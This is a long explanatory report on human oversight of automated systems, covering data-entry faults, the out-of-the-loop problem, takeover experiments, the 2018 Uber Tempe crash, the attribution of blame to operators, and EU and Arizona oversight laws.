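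Preselected answers cause a similar fault on forms. An office can measure it by leaving the field blank on a random half of its forms. If clerks answer "no" in 90% of cases when the form preselects it and in 60% when they have to choose, the preselection is causing many of the "no" answers.

People also shape entries to get the result they want, which may appear in the records as bunching on one side of a threshold. In the home-help example, an analyst might find many applicants with 50 to 52 points and hardly any with 48 or 49. Bunching alone does not prove that anyone cheated, because clerks may check borderline cases more carefully and find real needs. Comparing the answers with medical notes should show whether the needs are real. If clerks are inventing answers, the office should also ask why, since they may have no legitimate way to change a decision they know is wrong.

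Correcting for skewed entries leads operators to skew them more. Suppose shop managers inflate their forecasts by 20% to be sure of enough stock. Head office notices and divides every forecast by 1.2. An honest manager who expects to sell 120 units now gets stock for only 100, and soon learns to inflate too. If the others then inflate more to beat the correction, the forecasts no longer reflect demand. An algorithm that learns from past entries can cause the same spiral without anyone at head office deciding to correct the forecasts.

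Categories can produce unreliable data even when everyone is honest. Clerks who cannot find an answer that fits, as happened in Poland's job centres, tend to choose the closest one, and they may not all choose the same one. A simple test is to give ten clerks the same written case. If their answers split between three categories, the categories need revising. Heavy use of "other" and notes that contradict the chosen answer are signs of the same problem.

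Data that were correct when entered can also be wrong by the time the system uses them. An answer about a stop arm may go out of date in seconds, and a statement of income in months. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator in its reply that its cars would not act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. That protects against changes the car's sensors can detect. A benefits program cannot detect that an applicant lost her job last week, so it needs the age of each entry. Analysts should check how old entries are when the system uses them and look for values that stay the same much longer than they should.

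Operators may stop entering data carefully if they never find out what happened to their entries. An interviewer can check for this by asking operators what the system did with the last unusual thing they reported. If nobody knows, they probably can't see what difference careful entries make.

### A specification for data entry

The specification below is meant to prevent or reveal these faults. The right-hand column applies it to the question about the school bus.

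| Requirement | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per question | Asks about each fact separately | "Is this a school bus?", then "Are its lights flashing or its stop arms out?" |
| Uncertainty | Accepts "sure", "unsure" and "cannot tell", and acts differently on each | After "unsure" or "cannot tell", the car stays stopped and a second assistant looks |
| "Does not fit" | Takes a short description and sends it to someone who can act on it | The bus has broken down, and a police officer is waving cars past |
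| Reason code | Records the evidence for an answer, or the reason for a correction, in one click | "Stop arms folded" or "view blocked" |
| Time limit | Stores the time of the observation and discards the entry when it is too old | The answer lapses after a few seconds |
| Return message | Shows whether the system used the entry and what happened next | "The car passed the bus after your answer", with the video |
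| Sampled check | Compares a sample of entries with an independent record | Video from the bus's own cameras |

The "does not fit" and uncertainty fields are useful only if they change what the system does. An "unsure" button, for example, achieves nothing if the system treats it as a "no".

For questions where one wrong answer is much worse than the other, the system should require two people to agree before it leaves a safe state. The second person helps less if both are looking at the same blurred picture.

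Extra fields take time to fill in. In the queue example, adding five seconds to each 30-second answer reduces the ten assistants' capacity from 20 requests a minute to about 17. It makes sense to require the full specification for questions with serious consequences and a single click for minor ones, such as whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat.

The return message can also help clerks manipulate entries, because a clerk who sees that a "no" added 15 points knows how to get the next applicant over the threshold. The system should therefore show the effect only after the clerk has submitted the answers. The clerk should still be able to correct a real mistake by entering a reason code, and the system should keep both versions. Hiding the effect permanently would make entries harder to manipulate, but it would also prevent honest clerks from noticing that the program had misread an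 answer.

Penalties for errors affect whether operators admit they are unsure. Waymo says in its letter that it decertifies assistants immediately for mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. This keeps someone who has misunderstood a rule away from the cars, but it may also encourage assistants to choose "cannot tell" whenever they could be blamed, or to keep quiet about a mistake nobody has noticed. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company that also replied to the senator, says it investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. Counting "cannot tell" answers by question and by operator helps show why operators choose it. If everyone chooses it for the same question, the question or the picture is probably poor, but one person who chooses it for every question may need training or reassurance.

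### Checking a sample against an independent record

In its reply to the senator, Tesla describes random audits: trained staff review help requests and judge whether the assistant took the right action. These audits can catch careless answers, but if reviewers see only what the assistant saw, they may repeat a mistake caused by a bad camera angle. The Austin bus had its own cameras to film passing vehicles, and their footage is a much better check because it doesn't depend on what the assistant saw. A benefits office could likewise check income against payroll records, and a plant could check a logged tank level against a reading taken by hand.

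As with planted errors, a small sample gives only a rough error rate. A random sample will also miss rare questions. If one request in a thousand concerns a school bus, 200 random requests will include 0.2 of them on average. Reviewers should therefore sample each type of question separately and check every answer to the most dangerous types, if there are few enough.

Structured judgements often cannot be checked against an independent record. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses human judgement to distinguish between cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart, which also suggests a way to test such judgements. An office could group past applicants whose other data are practically the same, then see whether the clerk's judgement predicts how they got on later. If it does, the clerk is contributing something the program lacks. If it doesn't, the office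 can try rewording the question before dropping it, because the clerks may know something useful that the available answers do not let them record.

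## Testing whether performance becomes more consistent

To test whether performance has become more consistent, an organisation has to look separately at differences between operators, changes in one operator's work over time, and differences in performance between ordinary and unusual conditions. Checking a sample of entries only shows how often the data are wrong.

The invented error rates below are for three clerks in a benefits office and for a program that later takes over their decisions. The program's rates are for final decisions, after any corrections by a clerk. An unusual case might be an applicant with income in two countries.

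| | Ordinary cases, start of shift | Ordinary cases, end of shift | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 0.5% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Clerk B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9% |
| Clerk C | 2.5% | 3.5% | 13% |
| Program, whoever is on duty | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% |

When the clerks decide, an applicant's chance of an error depends on who is on duty and how tired they are. The program removes both differences because it applies one rule at every desk and every hour. But it widens the gap in error rates between ordinary and unusual cases from an average of 8 percentage points to 39.5.

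The gap grows partly because the program relies on rules or past cases that don't cover unusual applicants well. A clerk who has never seen such an applicant can at least notice that something is odd and call a colleague. A clerk supervising the program might still catch its mistake, but people who have been watching a system are often slow to step in.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers call this slower or poorer response the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators have to keep track of the situation when they choose each action, but once the system chooses, they can lose track without any immediate consequence. When the system fails, they have to notice the failure and work out what is happening before they can act.

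Suppose a tank will overflow in 60 seconds. An operator who has been working the valve needs 10 seconds to decide what to do and 10 to do it. An operator who has only been watching also needs 45 seconds to find out which valves are open and how fast the level is rising, so they finish five seconds too late. The second operator may be just as skilled and may not trust the system at all, so this problem is distinct from skill loss and automation bias, although either can make it worse.

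The watching operator lacks situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of the facts that matter and what they mean. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes a supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. An organisation that tested its operators on an early, error-prone version of a system should therefore test them again once the system has improved.

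The problem may also affect people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, such as editing files or making payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. The paper cites research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper argues from earlier studies, so it gives no figure for how much slower these supervisors become.

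Operators usually have more time to take over in office work than when a tank is filling, but they may not use that time well. Vu and colleagues report research in which people took longer to resume control when they felt no time pressure or when they were doing several tasks at once.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

The main evidence that a higher degree of automation makes takeovers harder comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 to +1, and a value of +1 for performance means that every increase in automation came with better performance.

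| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence is strongest for the improvement in routine work. The evidence for reduced workload was borderline, and in two experiments workload rose sharply with automation.

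Later work also supports the finding that automation improves routine performance. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) asked 41 people to classify targets that four drones had photographed in a simulated surveillance mission. Participants did better when they approved the drones' classifications or could reverse them afterwards than when they classified the targets themselves.

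The correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a value of −0.34 could come from delays of one second or one minute. Onnasch and colleagues also had to treat statistically insignificant differences as ties, which may have hidden real effects in small experiments.

The trade-off was much stronger in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, although this figure is based on only a few experiments. The researchers suggest that choosing actions helps people keep track of the situation. They advise leaving operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious concern. They found no medium degree of automation that brought the benefits without the risk.

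### The 2025 study of return to manual control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested takeovers with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft pass too close to each other. For half the participants, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided which pairs needed action. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

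Each participant worked through three 30-minute scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. The software handled 24 correctly and missed the same six in both versions. Participants with the more automated version resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group did, but took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve them.

The study only partly confirms the pattern. Takeovers were slower with more automation, as the meta-analysis would predict, but they were not significantly less accurate. Workload was lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection, so the study cannot confirm those parts of the pattern. No group worked without automation throughout, so the study compares two degrees of automation and cannot show that either was worse than none.

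The likelier explanation for the delay is that participants with the highlighting software were already inspecting pairs of aircraft when it missed a conflict. Lost skill is an unlikely reason, because all the participants had practised resolving conflicts by hand earlier in the same session. The delay could be longer in a real control room, where failures are much rarer than one conflict in five and operators may not have worked manually for months.

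Performance also varied more within individuals than between them. Within-person differences accounted for about 63% of the variation in whether people resolved a missed conflict and 85% of the variation in how long they took. Some of this may be because certain conflicts were harder to spot. Still, testing each operator once would be a poor way to find out who is good at taking over.

Part of that variation was related to people's workload and fatigue. When participants rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds that they would resolve the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. The factor was 1.40 for fatigue. Higher trust in the automation was associated with better accuracy, whereas an earlier study by the same group had linked it to slower responses. A manager could use workload and fatigue ratings to decide when someone needs a break,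 but the evidence on trust is too inconsistent for this.

### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and only one of those four measured performance after a failure. In that experiment, which involved air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no difference.

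Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found that situation awareness rose as software took over more of the crews' procedures, but found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment simulated a stuck valve when it should have simulated a failure of the automation. The procedure software kept working and could help the crew deal with the valve. The experimenters measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, when they should have asked for the current readings. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect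 a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

The objection about the valve is persuasive, because an operator whose software still works is not taking over from it. But the objection only removes one piece of contrary evidence and adds no supporting evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. A plant therefore cannot assume that its experienced crews will struggle as students did, or that they won't. It has to test them by making the automation itself fail.

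### A better average and a worse rare case

In the benefits office, the clerks' errors average 2% in ordinary cases and 10% in unusual ones, while the program's final error rates are 0.5% and 40%. If unusual cases make up 1% of the total, 100,000 applications produce these errors:

| | Errors in 99,000 ordinary cases | Errors in 1,000 unusual cases | Total | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
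| Clerks | 1,980 | 100 | 2,080 | 2.08% |
| Program | 495 | 400 | 895 | about 0.9% |

The average error rate falls by more than half, but applicants with unusual cases are four times as likely to be affected by an error. A monthly report that gives only the average would show a clear success.

Whether the program is better overall depends on how common unusual cases are and how much harm the errors do. The two averages would be equal if about 4.8% of cases were unusual. If 1% of cases are unusual, the program does more harm than the clerks when an error in an unusual case is more than about five times as bad as one in an ordinary case. This could easily be true in a chemical plant, where an ordinary error wastes some steam and an error during a runaway reaction may kill someone.

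Sending unusual cases to the clerks would be better than either arrangement. If the office could recognise all of them in advance and the clerks kept their 10% error rate, there would be 595 errors in total. Both conditions are hard to meet. A program often fails on a case because nothing marked it as unusual, and clerks who see only 1,000 cases a year instead of 100,000 may make more errors.

### When every site fails together

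Using one system everywhere also makes failures at different sites more likely to coincide. Suppose an organisation has 20 sites, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year whether the sites fail independently or all share one fault, but the spread around that average is much wider if they share a fault.

| | Sites fail independently | Sites all fail together |
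|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | √(20 × 0.02 × 0.98), about 0.6 | 20 × √(0.02 × 0.98), about 2.8 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 67% | 98% |
| Chance of three or more failures | 0.7% | 2% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | Practically zero | 2% |

The shared system has no failures in 98% of years, so it usually looks more reliable. In the other 2%, every site fails, and none can lend staff or take over another's work. A milder version of this problem occurred during San Francisco's power cut, when many Waymo cars needed the same kind of help at once. Real faults are often only partly shared, for example because sites use the same software but different sensors. The spread then falls between the values in the two columns.

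Finding a fault that the sites share takes an outside standard, such as a blind review or an independent measurement, because comparing the sites with each other will not reveal it.

Installing an update at one site and waiting before installing it elsewhere limits how many sites a new fault can reach. Keeping a different backup system at some sites does the same for existing faults. Both measures make the sites less uniform for a while, so an applicant at one office may get a different answer from an applicant at another. That may not be worth accepting when people are applying for a minor benefit, but a hospital group has good reason to accept some difference between sites to avoid losing all of them on the same day.

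### Unclear authority and uneven interventions

Operators who recognise the same fault can respond differently because they have different ideas of what they are allowed to do. One stops the system, another calls a manager, and a third waits because a colleague recently got into trouble. One operator may also respond inconsistently for this reason, as at the plant Bainbridge described, where night-shift operators took manual control only when management was absent.

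A replay test can measure this variation. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

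The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than participants with more experience, who tended to give the robot time to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the study is more useful as a model for a test than as evidence of how experts behave. Agreement between supervisors is also not enough. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with people's help, so supervisors who all intervened there would have agreed on the worse choice.

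All 27 participants had the same authority, which means their differences came from judgement. A workplace test has to separate the two causes. The tester can replay a case to each supervisor alone, pause it at the same moments, and ask:

1. What is happening?
2. What should happen next?
3. Are you allowed to do that yourself, without asking anyone?

If supervisors disagree about what is happening, they need better information or training. If they agree about that and want to take the same action, but disagree about whether they may take it, their authority is unclear. The tester can check this by giving a randomly chosen half of the supervisors a one-page statement of what they may do, then comparing the two halves on new cases.

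A simple score is the chance that two supervisors picked at random would act differently in the same case. If six out of ten stop a truck and four let it continue, that chance is 53%. If nine stop it and one does not, the chance is 20%. Some cases should need no intervention, as in a simulator test of override rights.

Supervisors may act more boldly in a replay than they would at work, because stopping a recording doesn't lose production or anger a manager. Replays may therefore overstate supervisors' practical authority, so the tester should compare their answers with what they did in similar real incidents.

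### Whether variability is worth keeping

Some safety researchers think trying to make operators uniform is a mistake. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call human variability "an indispensable asset". They argue that designers and managers always imagine work somewhat differently from how people do it, since no one can foresee every condition. People adapt to the conditions that weren't foreseen, and a system that appears well designed may work only because they do.

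In one of their examples, from heart surgery, a hospital introduced new monitoring equipment whose default display did not let the anaesthetic team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff developed an elaborate routine of relabelling channels and rearranging windows before each operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Banning the routine for the sake of consistency would have made the operations less safe.

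The opposing view is much older. Hollnagel and Dekker trace it to Frederick Taylor, who wrote in 1911 that work would become more reliable and efficient if people followed their instructions exactly, and to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 stressed that people are more fallible than machines. There are still good reasons to want less variation. Two applicants with the same circumstances should get the same benefit, whichever clerk they see. Adaptation can also go wrong, as it did for the excavator operator in New South Wales who worked his way into an active bulldozer strip. In one of the retail trials, buyers who departed from an algorithm's recommendations reduced profits overall.

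Hollnagel and Dekker mostly describe adaptations that succeeded, so their examples cannot show how often adaptation helps. They also want to keep variability "within acceptable limits" and object mainly to using compliance to do so, which narrows the disagreement. Separating variation in operators' actions from variation in results narrows it further. If managers at Yokkaichi had made operators keep the valves at fixed settings, the operators' actions would have been consistent but the liquid level would have varied.

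An organisation should therefore try to reduce variation in results, and restrict differences in method only when they make results worse. When an operator departs from a procedure, a reviewer can ask what was different about the case. If the operator can point to a relevant fact, such as a display that hides blood pressure, the procedure or the equipment probably needs to change. If several operators treat the same case differently and none can give a reason, a common rule is likely to help.

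### A test plan

The US Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2024) describes full-scale tests in which people operate automation that nuclear utilities plan to install. Smaller organisations can also test automation with operators before relying on it, using a simulator, a test copy of the software or a set of old cases.

The test should record error rates separately for ordinary and unusual cases, and how long operators take to notice a failure and to correct it. All operators should handle some of the same cases, to show differences between people, and similar cases again a few weeks later, to show changes over time. Small samples can exaggerate both. A clerk with a true error rate of 2% will usually make between one and eight errors in 200 cases, so a colleague who makes twice as many errors is not necessarily worse.

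The tester should select unusual cases deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 applications would contain only about ten. At the error rates in the example, the clerks would get one of those ten wrong and the program four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 unusual cases, the expected result is 10 errors by the clerks and 40 by the program, which is much harder to explain by chance. To estimate the overall error rate, the tester then has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is in real work, here 99% ordinary and 1% unusual.

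Automation failures need different treatment, because people become more alert when they expect them. In a driving-simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation failed silently in every automated trial and steered towards a motorcycle. The researchers had warned participants that it might cause collisions. This is a sensible way to study how drivers intervene, but it probably makes participants more watchful than they would be after months of trouble-free driving.

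Researchers can better estimate ordinary vigilance by giving many operators one surprise failure each, at an unpredictable point in a long simulated session. If 4 out of 40 operators miss it, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 24%. Later sessions can include more failures to show how much individual operators vary.

The organisation has to measure manual performance, including in unusual cases, before the system takes over, because afterwards it may have no one in full practice to compare with. An office that handles 100 applications a day gets about one unusual case a day, so collecting 100 unusual cases would take over three months. It can shorten this by using old cases. If there are several sites, some should start using the system later than others, so that a change in the weather, the staff or the applicants is not mistaken for an effect of the automation.

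The order of the conditions also matters. The air traffic study *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* put the same controllers through three eight-minute conditions: high automation, low automation, and high automation with malfunctions. Using the same people and keeping the number of aircraft almost constant makes the conditions easier to compare. But the malfunctions always came last, when controllers may have been more tired or better practised. Varying the order would separate the effect of the malfunctions from the effects of fatigue and practice.

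The takeover tests should continue after the launch, for example at three, six and twelve months. Participants in the study by Griffiths and colleagues used the automation for only 90 minutes, and an equally short trial in a plant would miss any loss of skill over a year.

**Results that should stop the rollout.** Managers should agree on these before the test starts, while nobody knows which limits the system will exceed.

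| Result | Why it should stop the rollout |
|---|---|
| Errors in unusual cases exceed the manual rate by more than the agreed margin | A better average does not help the people in those cases |
| In a simulated fault, harm occurs before operators can respond, and nothing else prevents it | Training cannot create the missing time |
| Supervisors agree on the problem but not on whether they may intervene | The response will depend on who is on duty |
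| One fault disables several sites, and they have no separate backup | No site can cover for the others |
| Takeovers get slower or less accurate from one round of tests to the next | Longer use may make them worse still |

The agreed margin should reflect the harm an error can do. An office might accept a few more mistakes in unusual cases if applicants can get them corrected within days, whereas a plant might accept none. If a result exceeds its limit, the organisation should quickly return to the last arrangement that passed the tests, while enough staff can still do the work by hand.

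## Assigning responsibility to match authority

Tests like these show which failures operators can catch. The organisation must also decide who is responsible for the failures they cannot catch, preferably before anything goes wrong. After an accident, blame may fall on the operator, who is the easiest person to find and often the last to have touched the controls.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an automated system's failure on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

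One of her examples is the Three Mile Island accident. The control room had no direct reading of a critical cooling-water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the backup pumps. Managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error.

Rules sometimes direct blame to the operator. US aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even when the autopilot flies most of the route. Elish argues that airlines and manufacturers have divided control between people and software without dividing responsibility in the same way.

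Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians escaped blame. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had also given the technicians no sign that it was malfunctioning. Operators therefore seem most exposed to blame when an accident makes news at once and they could see that something was wrong. A few well-known cases can't show how often this happens, and Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

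### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

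| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend | Still looking down; an attentive driver would now have had Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
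| 0.02 | Still travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software kept switching its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the driver time to act. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

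The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had been looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later disputed this account, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another, according to Newsday (2023).

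The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed, along with the state's limited oversight of testing and Herzberg's own decision to cross there. The company had made several choices that left more depending on the driver:

- About five months earlier, it had removed the second employee, who used to record events from the passenger seat. The driver took over that task.
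- It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had nevertheless caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, so it had reason to expect the problem.

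Prosecutors treated the company and the driver differently. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and referred Vasquez to the police for further investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019, *Fortune*).

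The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Both arguments have some force. Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and permission to use them, so she had some control over the outcome, and it was reasonable to hold her responsible for not watching. But the company had built its safety case on a person staying alert while a machine did nearly all the driving, which the NTSB says people are very poor at. The idea of a moral crumple zone describes the company's reliance on her attention better than it describes her failure to watch.

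The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and its findings are more useful to a job designer than the criminal case against the driver. When Uber resumed testing, it made three changes that punishing the driver would not have accomplished: it put a second employee back in the car, installed a camera that immediately reports a distracted driver, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Who gets the blame in a control room

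People can also blame operators who did what they were supposed to do. At the Israeli cheese factory where the best policy was always to obey the "empty" alert, Douer and colleagues described three incidents to a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated how properly the operator in each incident had acted (from 1 to 5) and how responsible the operator was for the loss (from 0 to 100%), and explained the ratings.

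In the first incident, an alert showed that a container was empty during a busy morning, and the operator started the cleaning cycle at once. But the container was full, and the factory had to throw away about 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled it half an hour earlier but was away on another task.

The operator who took part thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The supervisor held the operator fully responsible because a call to the supervisor might have prevented the loss. The two managers gave similar ratings for the same reason. The production-line worker agreed with them, reasoning that control-room mistakes stop production and make extra work for everyone else.

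The suggestion to call before flushing is impractical because there are roughly 3,900 alerts in a working month and only about one is false. An operator who called every time would make thousands of calls to save one container. Calling would make sense only for a container that someone had just filled, and in this story the supervisor was the one who knew that.

Douer and colleagues compare the ratings to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character or choices and overlook their circumstances. In their earlier laboratory experiments, participants also assigned more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. The factory study shows that five people in one factory can disagree completely about a routine mistake, which is a reason to settle responsibility beforehand. It apparently had only one rater from each job,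 so it cannot show that managers in general are harsher than operators, and each rater had an interest in how responsibility was assigned.

An employer can test its managers for hindsight bias. Half of them read an account of an incident up to the moment the operator acts, and the other half also read about the loss that followed. Both groups then rate the operator's decision. If the second group rates it much more harshly, they are judging the operator more by the loss than by the decision.

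### Choices that only make people feel responsible

Operators' sense of responsibility is also a poor guide to what they could have done. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but for some groups a simulated AI made only four, two or one of them selectable. The AI left the correct action available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. The participants then rated their responsibility.

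People who could select only one action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash than people with two, four or six options. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another, although none of their options could have saved the last drone. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the AI's developer, so the one-option group had not shifted responsibility to the developer.

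The group given one option made the most accurate decisions, because they only had to accept the option the AI left them. Participants given two options did not do significantly better than those given six. The participants were not trained drone operators and their decisions had no real consequences, so the result may not hold for experienced crews.

Still, it shows how an employer could make operators feel accountable without giving them more power, just by adding buttons. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. The option to reject every action was probably one of them, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. An audit should therefore count the options and check whether each one can change the result.

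### What the law asks of overseers

Three recent laws deal with the gap between having a person in place and giving that person power.

The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

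Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer who blames a clerk for a bad form would have to explain why the form was suitable.

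Both articles put the duties on organisations, not on the individual overseer. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a detection rate, so an employer could appoint a trained person with a stop button and still allow only 90 seconds for a check that takes six minutes. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. Faas and colleagues, citing Sterz and others, argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

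These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

**The EU Platform Work Directive** protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, and can have the platform review the most serious ones. The platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

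The directive also requires that overseers have the authority to override automated decisions, and it protects them from being dismissed or disciplined by the platform for doing their job. The AI Act's two articles contain no such protection, which matters wherever staff are punished for missing a target because they disagreed with the system, as former staff said happened with nH Predict. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, its platform workers generally cannot rely on these rights against a private company.

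**Arizona's HB 2175**, in force since July 2026, is narrower. Before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source, which would include software. To know whether insurers comply, a regulator would need review times and a sample of cases to judge again, because a signature doesn't show how long someone looked at a file.

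### Whether oversight rules protect people or organisations

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to the system and override it at the wrong times. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

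Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the system went into use.

Defenders of human review can accept most of the evidence and still reject the conclusion. Many of the failures involve people who lacked time, independent information or permission to disagree. Reviewers who have all three can correct individual injustices that no general rule covers, as a judge did by ordering an insurer to pay for Dolores Millam's care. Abolishing review because most reviewers are weak would leave people harmed by a decision with nobody they can ask to reconsider it. Even after the Tempe crash, investigators approved of putting a second person back in the car.

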